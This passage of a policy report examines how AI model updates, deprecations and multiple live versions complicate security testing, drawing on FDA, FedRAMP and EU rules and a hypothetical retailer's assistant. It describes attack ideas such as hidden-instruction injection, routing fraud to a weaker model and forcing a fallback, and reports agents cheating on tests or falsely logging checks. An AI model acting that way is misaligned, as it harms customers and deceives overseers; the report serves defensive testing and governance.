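Anthropic's arrangements for outside review are still limited. The company must seek a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can also request a review. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached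 the right conclusions, for example in deciding that an update was minor.

On balance, the critics are right that developers should not have the final say, and the companies are right that a regulator would struggle to classify every update in advance. Both concerns could be addressed if a developer made the initial decision, as it does now, and kept a dated list of the updates it considered too small for a new report, with a sentence of reasons and the results of any quick tests. An outside body could then test a few of those updates. SB 53 makes it possible to punish a developer for ignoring its own criterion, but there would be little public evidence that a developer had applied the criterion too leniently, because it would not have written reports on the updates it considered too small.

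Starting in 2027, New York's new office could use its rule-making power to ask for such a list. California may also go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Continuing oversight would give officials a reason to look at a model between major releases, when the developer has decided there is nothing to report.

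## How medical devices, cloud services and connected products sort their changes

A company that writes its own definition of a substantial change can also interpret it leniently. Regulators have written the definitions in three other areas. The US medical device regulator can approve a maker's changes in advance. The US government's cloud programme sorts changes into types, each with its own duties. Under European product law, the treatment of a change depends mainly on whether the maker foresaw it and whether it raises the risk.

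### Medical devices: approval before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is poorly suited to software that a maker wants to keep retraining.

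A predetermined change control plan lets the maker seek approval for future changes when it applies to sell the device. Congress added such plans to the law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often the maker expects to update the device.
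- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass mark for each test.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA's current version, from 2025, keeps these parts. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change the plan describes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. If the maker departs from the plan, selling the device generally becomes illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order.

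The FDA recommends that a change plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining the device to make it more accurate or to adapt it to a particular group of its existing patients. Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. Changes too small to need an application don't belong in the plan, but the maker still has to document them.

### A worked example from intensive care

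One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. The maker has to show that the retrained model detects more than 89%. If it detects 915 of 1,000 emergencies in a test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

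0.915 − 1.96 × √(0.915 × 0.085 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.898

or 89.8%, so the model passes. If the maker had tested only 200 emergencies and the model had detected 183, the rate would still be 91.5%, but the lower end would be 87.6% and the model would fail. The maker therefore can't make the test easier by making it smaller.

The maker always compares each new version with the original device. If it compared each version with the previous one, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by two percentage points could all pass, taking sensitivity from 92% to 82%.

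In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but the maker wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses. The maker has to apply again because the plan includes no way to test predictions.

The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
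|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Using a thermal camera, or offering a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
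| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to detect more misplaced tubes | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The FDA had already agreed to the change, yet the maker has to apply again just because it couldn't carry out the agreed test.

### How often device makers use the plans

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

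Other counts differ from this one, though they all show that most AI devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. Together these make 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain the difference, since the radiology review found that the public database and the individual device summaries disagreed for nine of 34 devices.

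One likely barrier is that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying for authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to add such plans to EU device law, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't do this. Many makers avoid the problem by never updating the model, and according to *AEGIS*, they generally lock it after authorisation. Test results for a locked model stay valid for longer, but the model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

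Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and for correctly ruling out the disease. The maker used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, so the model couldn't score well by recognising patients it had already seen. The maker also checked that the update performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

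Outsiders can see less of what happens after an update. The radiology review found that the public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or the drop in performance that would prompt retraining. A hospital may therefore know that the maker can retrain a device, but not what would prompt the maker to retrain it.

### Cloud services: four types of significant change

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its older guidance, *Significant Changes*, quotes a federal definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". This definition is about as vague as the undefined "major" in the British Code. The current rules, in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), add types, tests and examples.

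| Type | How to recognise it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as ordinary patches, without major disruption | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Any significant change that doesn't fit another type | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing, including any new risks |
| Transformative | A rare change that alters the service's risks or requires customers to act very differently | Give notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after completing the security checks |
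| Certification class change | The service moves to a different class of certification | Undergo a new assessment |

Before a transformative change, the provider should also have an outside assessor review any security decisions that need human judgement. Providers have been able to adopt these rules since 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027 to keep a certification. Services certified under the older process, Rev5, have a grace period until 1 June 2027.

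In FedRAMP's examples, adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as by training on it, is a transformative change.

Suppose a company sells federal agencies an assistant much like the retailer's. If the company offers a newer model on the same approved service, the agencies might not hear about the change until two weeks afterwards. If the newer model runs on another company's service, the change is probably transformative and the agencies should get at least six weeks' notice. FedRAMP's examples don't include editing a system prompt or compressing a model, and a provider could plausibly treat either as routine tuning.

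These types depend largely on where data goes and how much work the change takes. Both criteria help identify changes that could expose data, but neither reliably shows whether a model has become easier to trick. A move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 within an approved service would probably be adaptive, even though Franco found the newer model easier to attack. FedRAMP expects providers to verify existing functions and secure settings after an adaptive change, but it doesn't specifically call for red teaming.

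FedRAMP's record-keeping rules are more useful for AI. Providers must keep auditable records of how they classified every potentially significant change and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice must explain the classification and name the person who approved the change. Frontier AI developers could list their minor updates in the same form.

### Connected products: a change that raises the risk

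The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

A "substantial modification" makes a product count as newly placed on the market. As Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains, whoever makes or commissions the change becomes the product's manufacturer for the purposes of the Act. Recital 39 of the Act describes two ways in which a software update can be substantial once the updated product is on the market:

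- It changes the product's intended purpose in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of cyber security risk.

A security update designed to reduce risk is not substantial if it doesn't change the product's intended purpose. Small functional changes, such as new icons, generally aren't substantial either. New features that alter a product's functions or performance are more likely to be substantial because they tend to give attackers more to attack. The Act gives the example of a new input field, where the manufacturer has to check what users enter. Releasing a feature together with a security fix doesn't change the feature's classification.

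The recital also lists new interface languages as minor. That is reasonable for menus, but adding a language to a smart speaker with a built-in language model can affect security. If an update lets people talk to the model in Finnish, attackers can also make their requests in Finnish, and a red team that tested only in English has no evidence of how the model handles them.

The Cyber Resilience Act is less clear about changes that the manufacturer foresaw but that raise the risk. Recital 38 describes substantial modifications as changes that the manufacturer did not foresee and that may stop the product from meeting the requirements. Recital 39 mentions foresight only in connection with the intended purpose. A manufacturer that planned from the start to let its speaker unlock the front door could rely on Recital 38, while a regulator could point to the increased risk under Recital 39. The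 European Commission published guidance on substantial modifications on 27 July 2026, but Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding.

### High-risk AI: changes foreseen at the first assessment

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These rules are separate from those for general-purpose models, so the Commission's one-third test does not apply. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

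Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined and documented in advance are exempt, but that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

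Suppose a recruitment company has built its system on a rented language model. It can foresee that the provider will eventually retire the current snapshot, but not how the replacement will treat applicants. If the company's written plan is only to "move to newer models when available", almost any replacement fits. The plan would be more informative if it specified the tests a new model must pass, including whether it ranks equally qualified applicants consistently. The FDA avoids this vagueness by reviewing each planned change together with its test.

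In July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. This gives the recruitment company an incentive to release its system before December 2027 and then describe every update as insignificant. The company could also delay a useful security improvement for fear of bringing the whole system under the Act.

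### When a retest would delay an urgent fix

Testing an update before release protects users from a faulty update, but it also leaves known weaknesses open for longer. Suppose someone posts a trick online that makes the retailer's assistant reveal other customers' addresses. The retailer has a fix, and a full retest would take ten days. If there is a 2% chance each day of an attack costing £500,000, waiting carries an expected loss of

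(1 − 0.98¹⁰) × £500,000 ≈ £91,000

Suppose the fix has a 5% chance of creating a new weakness that is just as costly and just as easy to find. If the retailer releases the fix immediately and tests it over the next ten days, the expected loss is only 5% of £91,000, or about £4,600, so it should release the fix before testing it. Testing first could be better if nobody outside the company knew about the original weakness, or if the fix could cause much greater damage than the attack.

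The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't treat updates that only reduce risk as substantial modifications, so manufacturers can release them without going through the process for a new product. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed the final guidance for reducing the risk that routine fixes would bring disproportionate duties. The coalition had lobbied for changes to the draft, so its approval is better evidence that the guidance suits manufacturers than that it protects users.

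Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, as Sorena's *Security updates vs functionality updates* explains, so that users can get a fix without accepting other changes. This is difficult with a language model because a new snapshot may resist attacks better but also write differently and use tools in new ways, and customers can't install one change without the others.

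In an emergency, FedRAMP instead postpones the checks. A provider can make even a transformative change without advance notice, but must notify its customers and complete the appropriate assessment afterwards. This suits AI better than an exemption based on what an update is designed to do, because a fix can have effects that its developers did not intend. For example, one of Anthropic's bug fixes in August 2025 exposed a worse bug.

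The type of fix also affects how much testing it needs before release. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that withholds any reply containing a street address. The filter leaves the model unchanged and can only remove replies, so it is unlikely to give anyone a new way to get someone else's address, though it may annoy a shopper who wants to confirm a delivery address. Retraining the model to keep addresses secret could change its answers to unrelated questions, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. The retailer could therefore release the filter after a quick check, then retrain the model and test it thoroughly while the filter is in place.

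### How far these rules suit general-purpose models

The maker of the intensive care alarm knows what the device must detect and can judge an update mainly by two numbers. The provider of a general-purpose model would have to list thousands of uses, and customers would soon find more. The list of possible failures is just as open-ended.

Adding more tests creates a statistical problem. Suppose a provider checks 100 behaviours and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless update. If the tests are independent, the chance that such an update fails at least one is

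1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Almost every update would fail. The provider could reduce the overall false alarm rate to about 5% by making each test 100 times less likely to fail a harmless update, but each test would then miss more real problems unless the provider collected much more data. The provider would still have no test for behaviours nobody thought to include.

Passing every test in a plan is weaker evidence of a language model's security than of a medical device's accuracy, because people who write jailbreaks look for cases that the tests missed. The tests in the FDA's example measure how well an alarm works for patients, who aren't trying to fool it, and the agency covers cyber security in separate guidance.

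A change of intended purpose is also a poor trigger for general-purpose models. The maker of the alarm had to apply again when it wanted to market the device's new ability to predict instability. A language model can become better at finding software vulnerabilities without any change to its stated purpose, which already included helping with programming. The provider may not know about the improvement.

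Some of the procedures carry over because they don't depend on a complete list of uses. A model provider can set the pass mark before running a test and compare every version with the last one that had a full security assessment. It can keep FedRAMP-style records of how it classified each change, including the approver's name. It can also plan for particular kinds of update, such as compressing a model to a given format, even if it can't predict every effect.

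A full change plan is more realistic for the retailer, whose assistant has only a few tasks. The plan could allow new snapshots of the same model and edits to the system prompt, provided the assistant passes the retailer's test of 1,000 attack prompts and refuses improper requests to a dummy refund system. A new tool or a model from a different provider would fall outside the plan and go to the red team for testing. The red team should help write the plan when it first tests the assistant, because it knows which parts of the system its results depend on.

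## Many versions in service at the same time

A change plan is harder to follow when versions of a model overlap, and in practice they do, as a techUK member warned the UK government in 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 18 Claude models that were still in service on 3 December 2026, from Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Google's release notes show at least eight general-purpose Gemini models in service that week, including four from the Gemini 4 generation.

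### How long a version lasts

Keeping an old model available takes computing capacity that the provider could use for a new one. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Deprecating a model means announcing its retirement and recommending a replacement, but the model keeps working for a time. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

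In mid-November, OpenAI listed 34 models or groups of snapshots that it planned to shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it may give less for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October it gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

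Google has moved faster, deprecating Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after its release on 13 August. Older models lasted longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was available for almost 16 months, according to Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

A cloud company that resells a model can set its own retirement dates. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives generally available models an 18-month life. It therefore scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire on Azure on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. A retailer that bought the model from Microsoft but checked OpenAI's schedule would have planned for the wrong day. Dates can also differ between one company's platforms. A customer wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, that they had found no shutdown date for the model on one Google platform and a date of 20 October 2026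 on another.

| Seller | Examples of lifetimes | Notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 12 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months | At least 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 16 months; GPT-4.1, 21 months | From two weeks to six months, by type of model | Fail |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8 weeks; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 months | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Often go to a newer model |
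| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, 18 months | At least 30 days for previews | Often go to a newer model |

The recommended replacement can also change before the old model retires. A reply to *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a schedule that recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5. By mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer that had promptly tested GPT-5.5 would have had to decide whether to use it anyway or test GPT-6.1 Sol.

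OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down the model they are based on. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, and it already accepts them only from its active customers. A retailer that misses the 6 January deadline will have to replace its fine-tuned model with an ordinary one and a longer system prompt, or train a model elsewhere. Either would be a much bigger change than moving to a newer snapshot.

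### When the same name leads to another model

Pinning protects a customer only while the provider keeps the pinned model in service. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error. Google often redirects requests for its retired models to another model. Since 8 October, it has redirected requests that specify Gemini 3.7 Flash by its full name to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

On 18 September Google wrote that it had not deprecated its Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November, and since 1 December it has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. A shop's AI assistant that was pinned to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer may still be working, but on a model its red team has never tested.

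An error takes the assistant offline, but the retailer finds out at once, whereas a redirect keeps the assistant running and can leave an untested model deciding on refunds. The redirect is probably better for an assistant that only recommends products. If the assistant can spend money, the retailer would do better to block the redirect by removing the old name from its software before the deadline, and to show shoppers a fixed message if no tested replacement is ready.

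Google's notices are mainly about whether customers' software will keep working. From 15 December, nine weeks after releasing Gemini 4 Argon, Google will send requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon. Releasebot quotes Google as saying that both models accept requests in the same format and advising customers to check spending limits and timeouts. The notice does not compare how well the two models resist attacks.

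One service can also run two versions of a model at the same time. When Microsoft retires a version, it upgrades many customers automatically, region by region, so a retailer with customers in two regions could run two versions for a while. A/B tests, such as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o, also give different users different versions. A tester who connects from one place or with one account may reach only one of them.

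Some services use a router, which is software that chooses a model for each request. The retailer might send questions about deliveries to a small, cheap model and complaints to a larger one. An attacker could then phrase a fraudulent refund request as a delivery question to try to reach the weaker model. The red team has to attack every model behind the router and try to steer requests to the wrong one.

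A backup model needs testing for the same reason. Sotiropoulos suggests that a chatbot business prepare to switch to another provider or a local model if its main one fails. If the backup is easier to trick, an attacker who can overload the main model can force a switch to it. A business that can't afford to test both models could use Sotiropoulos's simpler fallback, a basic service with scripted replies.

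### Which version a test result describes

Customers do not always get the version of a model that a company tests or advertises. In April 2025 Meta promoted its openly available model Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but Meta released different weights. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The same problem could also affect security testing if a red team attacked a cautious version and the developer then tuned it to refuse less often before releasing it.

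Even a test of the released weights may use a different set-up from the one customers use. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that each company had special access with relaxed security filters. This is a good way to find out what a model does by itself, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed against the commercial service, where the filters are on.

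OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published their results on 27 August, but the results were still useful to customers of the older models. Techzine reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than o3 to cooperate with abuse, and OpenAI will keep selling both until January 2027. However, it sells two snapshots of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, so a customer needs to know which one the testers used to apply a result for "GPT-4o" with confidence.

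Tests of preview models have a similar limit. Microsoft gives customers at least 30 days' notice before moving them from a preview to a newer preview or to the finished model, whether or not they want to move. A retailer that tested the preview has useful early evidence, but the finished model may behave differently.

Two models that a company sells at the same time can also behave very differently. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often an AI agent cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both were on sale when the tracker appeared, and customers who had asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting 3.8 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform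 release notes*, 3.8 Flash was still the default in late November in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, although customers could choose Neon.

A statement that "Gemini" has passed a test is therefore of little use to a customer. But the tracker measures vulnerability to attack separately from cheating. A model that cheats takes a shortcut without being attacked, whereas a vulnerable model follows an attacker's instructions, and a model could do either without the other. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to process. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon followed those instructions within 15 attacks only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, the best results of any models tested.

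Cheating can still matter to the retailer. An assistant might record that it checked a shopper's receipt before issuing a refund when it hadn't. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate adds up. If an assistant had an independent 8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 57% chance of cheating at least once in ten opportunities (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

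A useful test report therefore identifies the exact snapshot, the platform it ran on, the date, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and any special access the tester had. For models that customers can download, the tester can also give a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code. The British Code requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. A customer who rents a model through an API has no file to check and must rely on what the provider says.

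### Testing 48 configurations of one assistant

Suppose the retailer has four model versions in service, because its website, phone app, call centre and overseas shop moved to new models at different times. It has three system prompts, for shoppers, business customers and staff. It is halfway through replacing its guardrails, so two versions of those are running, and it has two sets of tools, one with refunds and one without. If every combination can occur, the number of configurations is

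4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48

If a full security test takes five days, testing them all takes 240 days. Gemini 3.7 Flash would have come and gone four times in that period. The retailer could instead fully test one configuration of each model version and spend half a day on a spot check of each of the others:

(4 × 5) + (44 × 0.5) = 42 days

The shorter plan is much more practical, but a spot check can easily miss a rare weakness. Suppose a full test makes 1,000 independent attempts at an attack and a spot check makes 100. If the attack works once in 200 tries on average, the full test has a 99% chance of finding it (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), and the spot check has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

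The plan can also miss weaknesses that come from a combination of settings. The staff prompt might let the assistant override the returns policy, which does little harm until the assistant also has the refund tool. If none of the four full tests includes both, only spot checks cover the combination. The 48 configurations contain 44 different pairs of settings, such as one prompt with one tool set, and four full tests can include at most 24 of them.

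Software testers often choose configurations so that every pair of settings, such as a particular model version and a particular prompt, appears together at least once. Here, 12 configurations are enough, because there are 12 combinations of model version and prompt, and the tester can vary the guardrails and tools across them to cover the remaining pairs.

| Plan | Full tests | Spot checks | Days |
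|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 48 | 0 | 240 |
| Cover every pair of settings | 12 | 36 | 78 |
| Cover every model version | 4 | 44 | 42 |

The middle plan could still miss a weakness that appears only when three particular settings are combined, such as an old model with the staff prompt and the refund tool. The red team should therefore also test any configuration that looks especially dangerous, even if it has already covered every pair of settings.

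Reducing the number of configurations saves more time than any sampling method. If the retailer finished replacing its guardrails and dropped two of its four model versions, it would have 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 12 configurations and could fully test all of them in 60 days. None of these plans is fast enough for an emergency. Sotiropoulos suggests that a chatbot business patch critical vulnerabilities in outside software within 48 hours. A business that follows this advice needs a much shorter test for those patches and a fuller one afterwards.

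### Inventories, notice and rollback

The retailer can't choose what to test until it knows what it is running. The UK government's Code requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect, and to control their versions. Sotiropoulos notes that a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, covers libraries but not models or datasets, and that equivalents for AI are only emerging. The retailer will therefore probably have to record its models, prompts, filters and tools itself.

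Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model, which can reveal a forgotten system that still uses an old model. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the model list that customers' software can read, so the retailer could set up an automatic warning. Most of the work of an inventory is keeping it current, since one employee can create a new configuration in a minute by editing a prompt.

Under provision 7.4 of the Code, operators shall tell users about a model update before making it. The Code sets no period, but Sotiropoulos's guide suggests one month. That month has to fit within the notice the provider gives. Anthropic's 60 days would leave the retailer about 30 to choose and test a replacement, enough for six full tests. The three months OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 would leave time for 12. Google's 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon is shorter than the suggested month, so the retailer would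 have to switch early to another model or give its shoppers less warning.

A month's notice is also unsuitable for an urgent fix, because it would leave the weakness open and might alert attackers to it. The wording of provision 7.4 allows the retailer to give a few hours' notice in that case. The Code separately requires operators to tell users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly.

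Provision 11.3 recommends that developers help operators to evaluate model changes, for example with previews and versioned APIs. Previews give the retailer more time to test, but it has to repeat some tests on the finished model. Versioned APIs let it keep the old model for most shoppers while it tries the new one on a few. A staged release like this limits the damage from a bad update, but while it lasts the retailer has more configurations to test, with 12 added for each extra model version in the example.

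The Code also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. The retailer should save the model name, prompt, guardrails and tool settings together, since restoring only one of them could create a combination that nobody has tested. It also has to roll back before the provider retires the old model. If it moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 on 25 November 2026, it could go back for only five days. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so customers who can afford it can roll back later.

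Retirement also makes some comparisons impossible. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, but doesn't currently offer the public access to them. The retailer can save an old model's replies and compare a new model's replies with them. But once the old model is retired, the retailer can't find out whether a newly discovered attack would have worked on it, or measure every future version against the original, which the FDA's example of the intensive care alarm requires.

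### Retesting old versions after a new attack

An attack found against one version may work against others that are still in service. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public competition in which people attacked 50 AI agents from ten leading developers. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

Suppose someone finds an attack on one of the retailer's four model versions, and the chance that it works on each of the other three is *t*. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one other version is vulnerable is

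1 − (1 − *t*)³

which is 39% when *t* is 15% and 88% when *t* is 50%. The retailer should therefore try every new attack on all of its versions, including those it hasn't updated for months. This costs little, because it only has to replay one attack and its variations. The harder part is hearing about the attack, which depends on providers and researchers sharing what they find.

### Models that nobody can recall

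When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. If the developer later finds a weakness, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. Some users will never hear about the correction. Others may have fine-tuned or compressed the original and published the result under a new name.

In Gray Swan's test, hidden instructions succeeded against Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, iAfrica reports. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that a company hosting such a model itself would want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. The company must also supply its own filters.

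Provision 11.1.1 of the Code requires developers to have mechanisms and contingency plans to reduce the security risks of systems they can't update. The retailer counts as a developer if it adapts the model. Its most reliable measure is to limit what a deceived assistant can do. It could remove the refund tool, restrict the assistant to the current shopper's orders and filter the assistant's replies. It could also switch to another model.

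Sotiropoulos suggests that an organisation with an open model respond to poisoned training data by stopping outside contributions, checking its datasets and returning to an earlier version that passes automated tests. These steps repair the organisation's own copy, but it also has to publish the hashes of the affected files so that other users can check whether they have one of them.

### Staying with a tested version or moving on

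Pinning keeps the retailer on the model that the red team examined. It also gives the retailer time to avoid an update that turns out badly, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. A newer version isn't necessarily harder to attack, as Franco's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest. A retailer that changes models every few weeks may also never finish testing any of them.

But attackers also have longer to study a pinned model and share attacks that work. Fixes usually arrive in new versions, and Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that will receive no more updates. A customer that waits for a retirement notice before upgrading has to test the replacement under a deadline, and may have to skip several generations at once.

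The retailer should pin its assistant to one version, but only temporarily. It can start testing a likely replacement soon after release, while there is time to reject it, and switch once the new version does at least as well against the retailer's own test attacks. The retailer should keep the old version available for a few weeks in case of trouble, then retire it, since keeping it adds configurations to test. Switching early is especially worthwhile if the new version fixes a weakness that affects the retailer's tools. If the pinned version has no known serious weakness and several months left, the retailer can wait.

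Gray Swan's nearly identical results for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon are reassuring about one kind of attack for customers that Google will move from Argon to Carbon. Gray Swan's test didn't include those customers' own prompts and tools, so they still need to test these with Carbon.

### Who can monitor the versions

The Code assigns some of the monitoring that techUK asked about to developers and the rest to operators. It also requires operators to test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and recommends using independent testers.

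Only the provider knows every version it has in service, when it points a model name to a different version, and what it changed. It may also see the same attack used against many customers. So it should publish which versions each security test covered and warn customers when a new attack works on an old model. But it can't test every customer's prompts and tools, and it may be reluctant to publicise weaknesses in models it still sells.

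The retailer knows its own configurations and can read its logs, so only it can discover that the staff prompt and the refund tool are dangerous together. A small business may not have anyone able to do this work, and would then need to hire a tester or buy the assistant from a company that accepts responsibility for testing it.

An outside body can use the same method to compare different companies' models and check whether a service has changed without notice. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new safety tests that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it evaluates, but it still reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions. Outsiders usually test a standard set-up, so their results are most useful for choosing a model and for deciding when to re-examine one already in use.

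The largest gap is between the provider's tests and the retailer's. A provider might test its new model without a refund tool, while the retailer assumes the provider's red team has tested for attacks on agents that handle money. Contracts could close this gap by stating which versions and configurations each party will test, how much notice the provider will give before switching a model name to a different version, and who must retest the older versions when a new attack appears.
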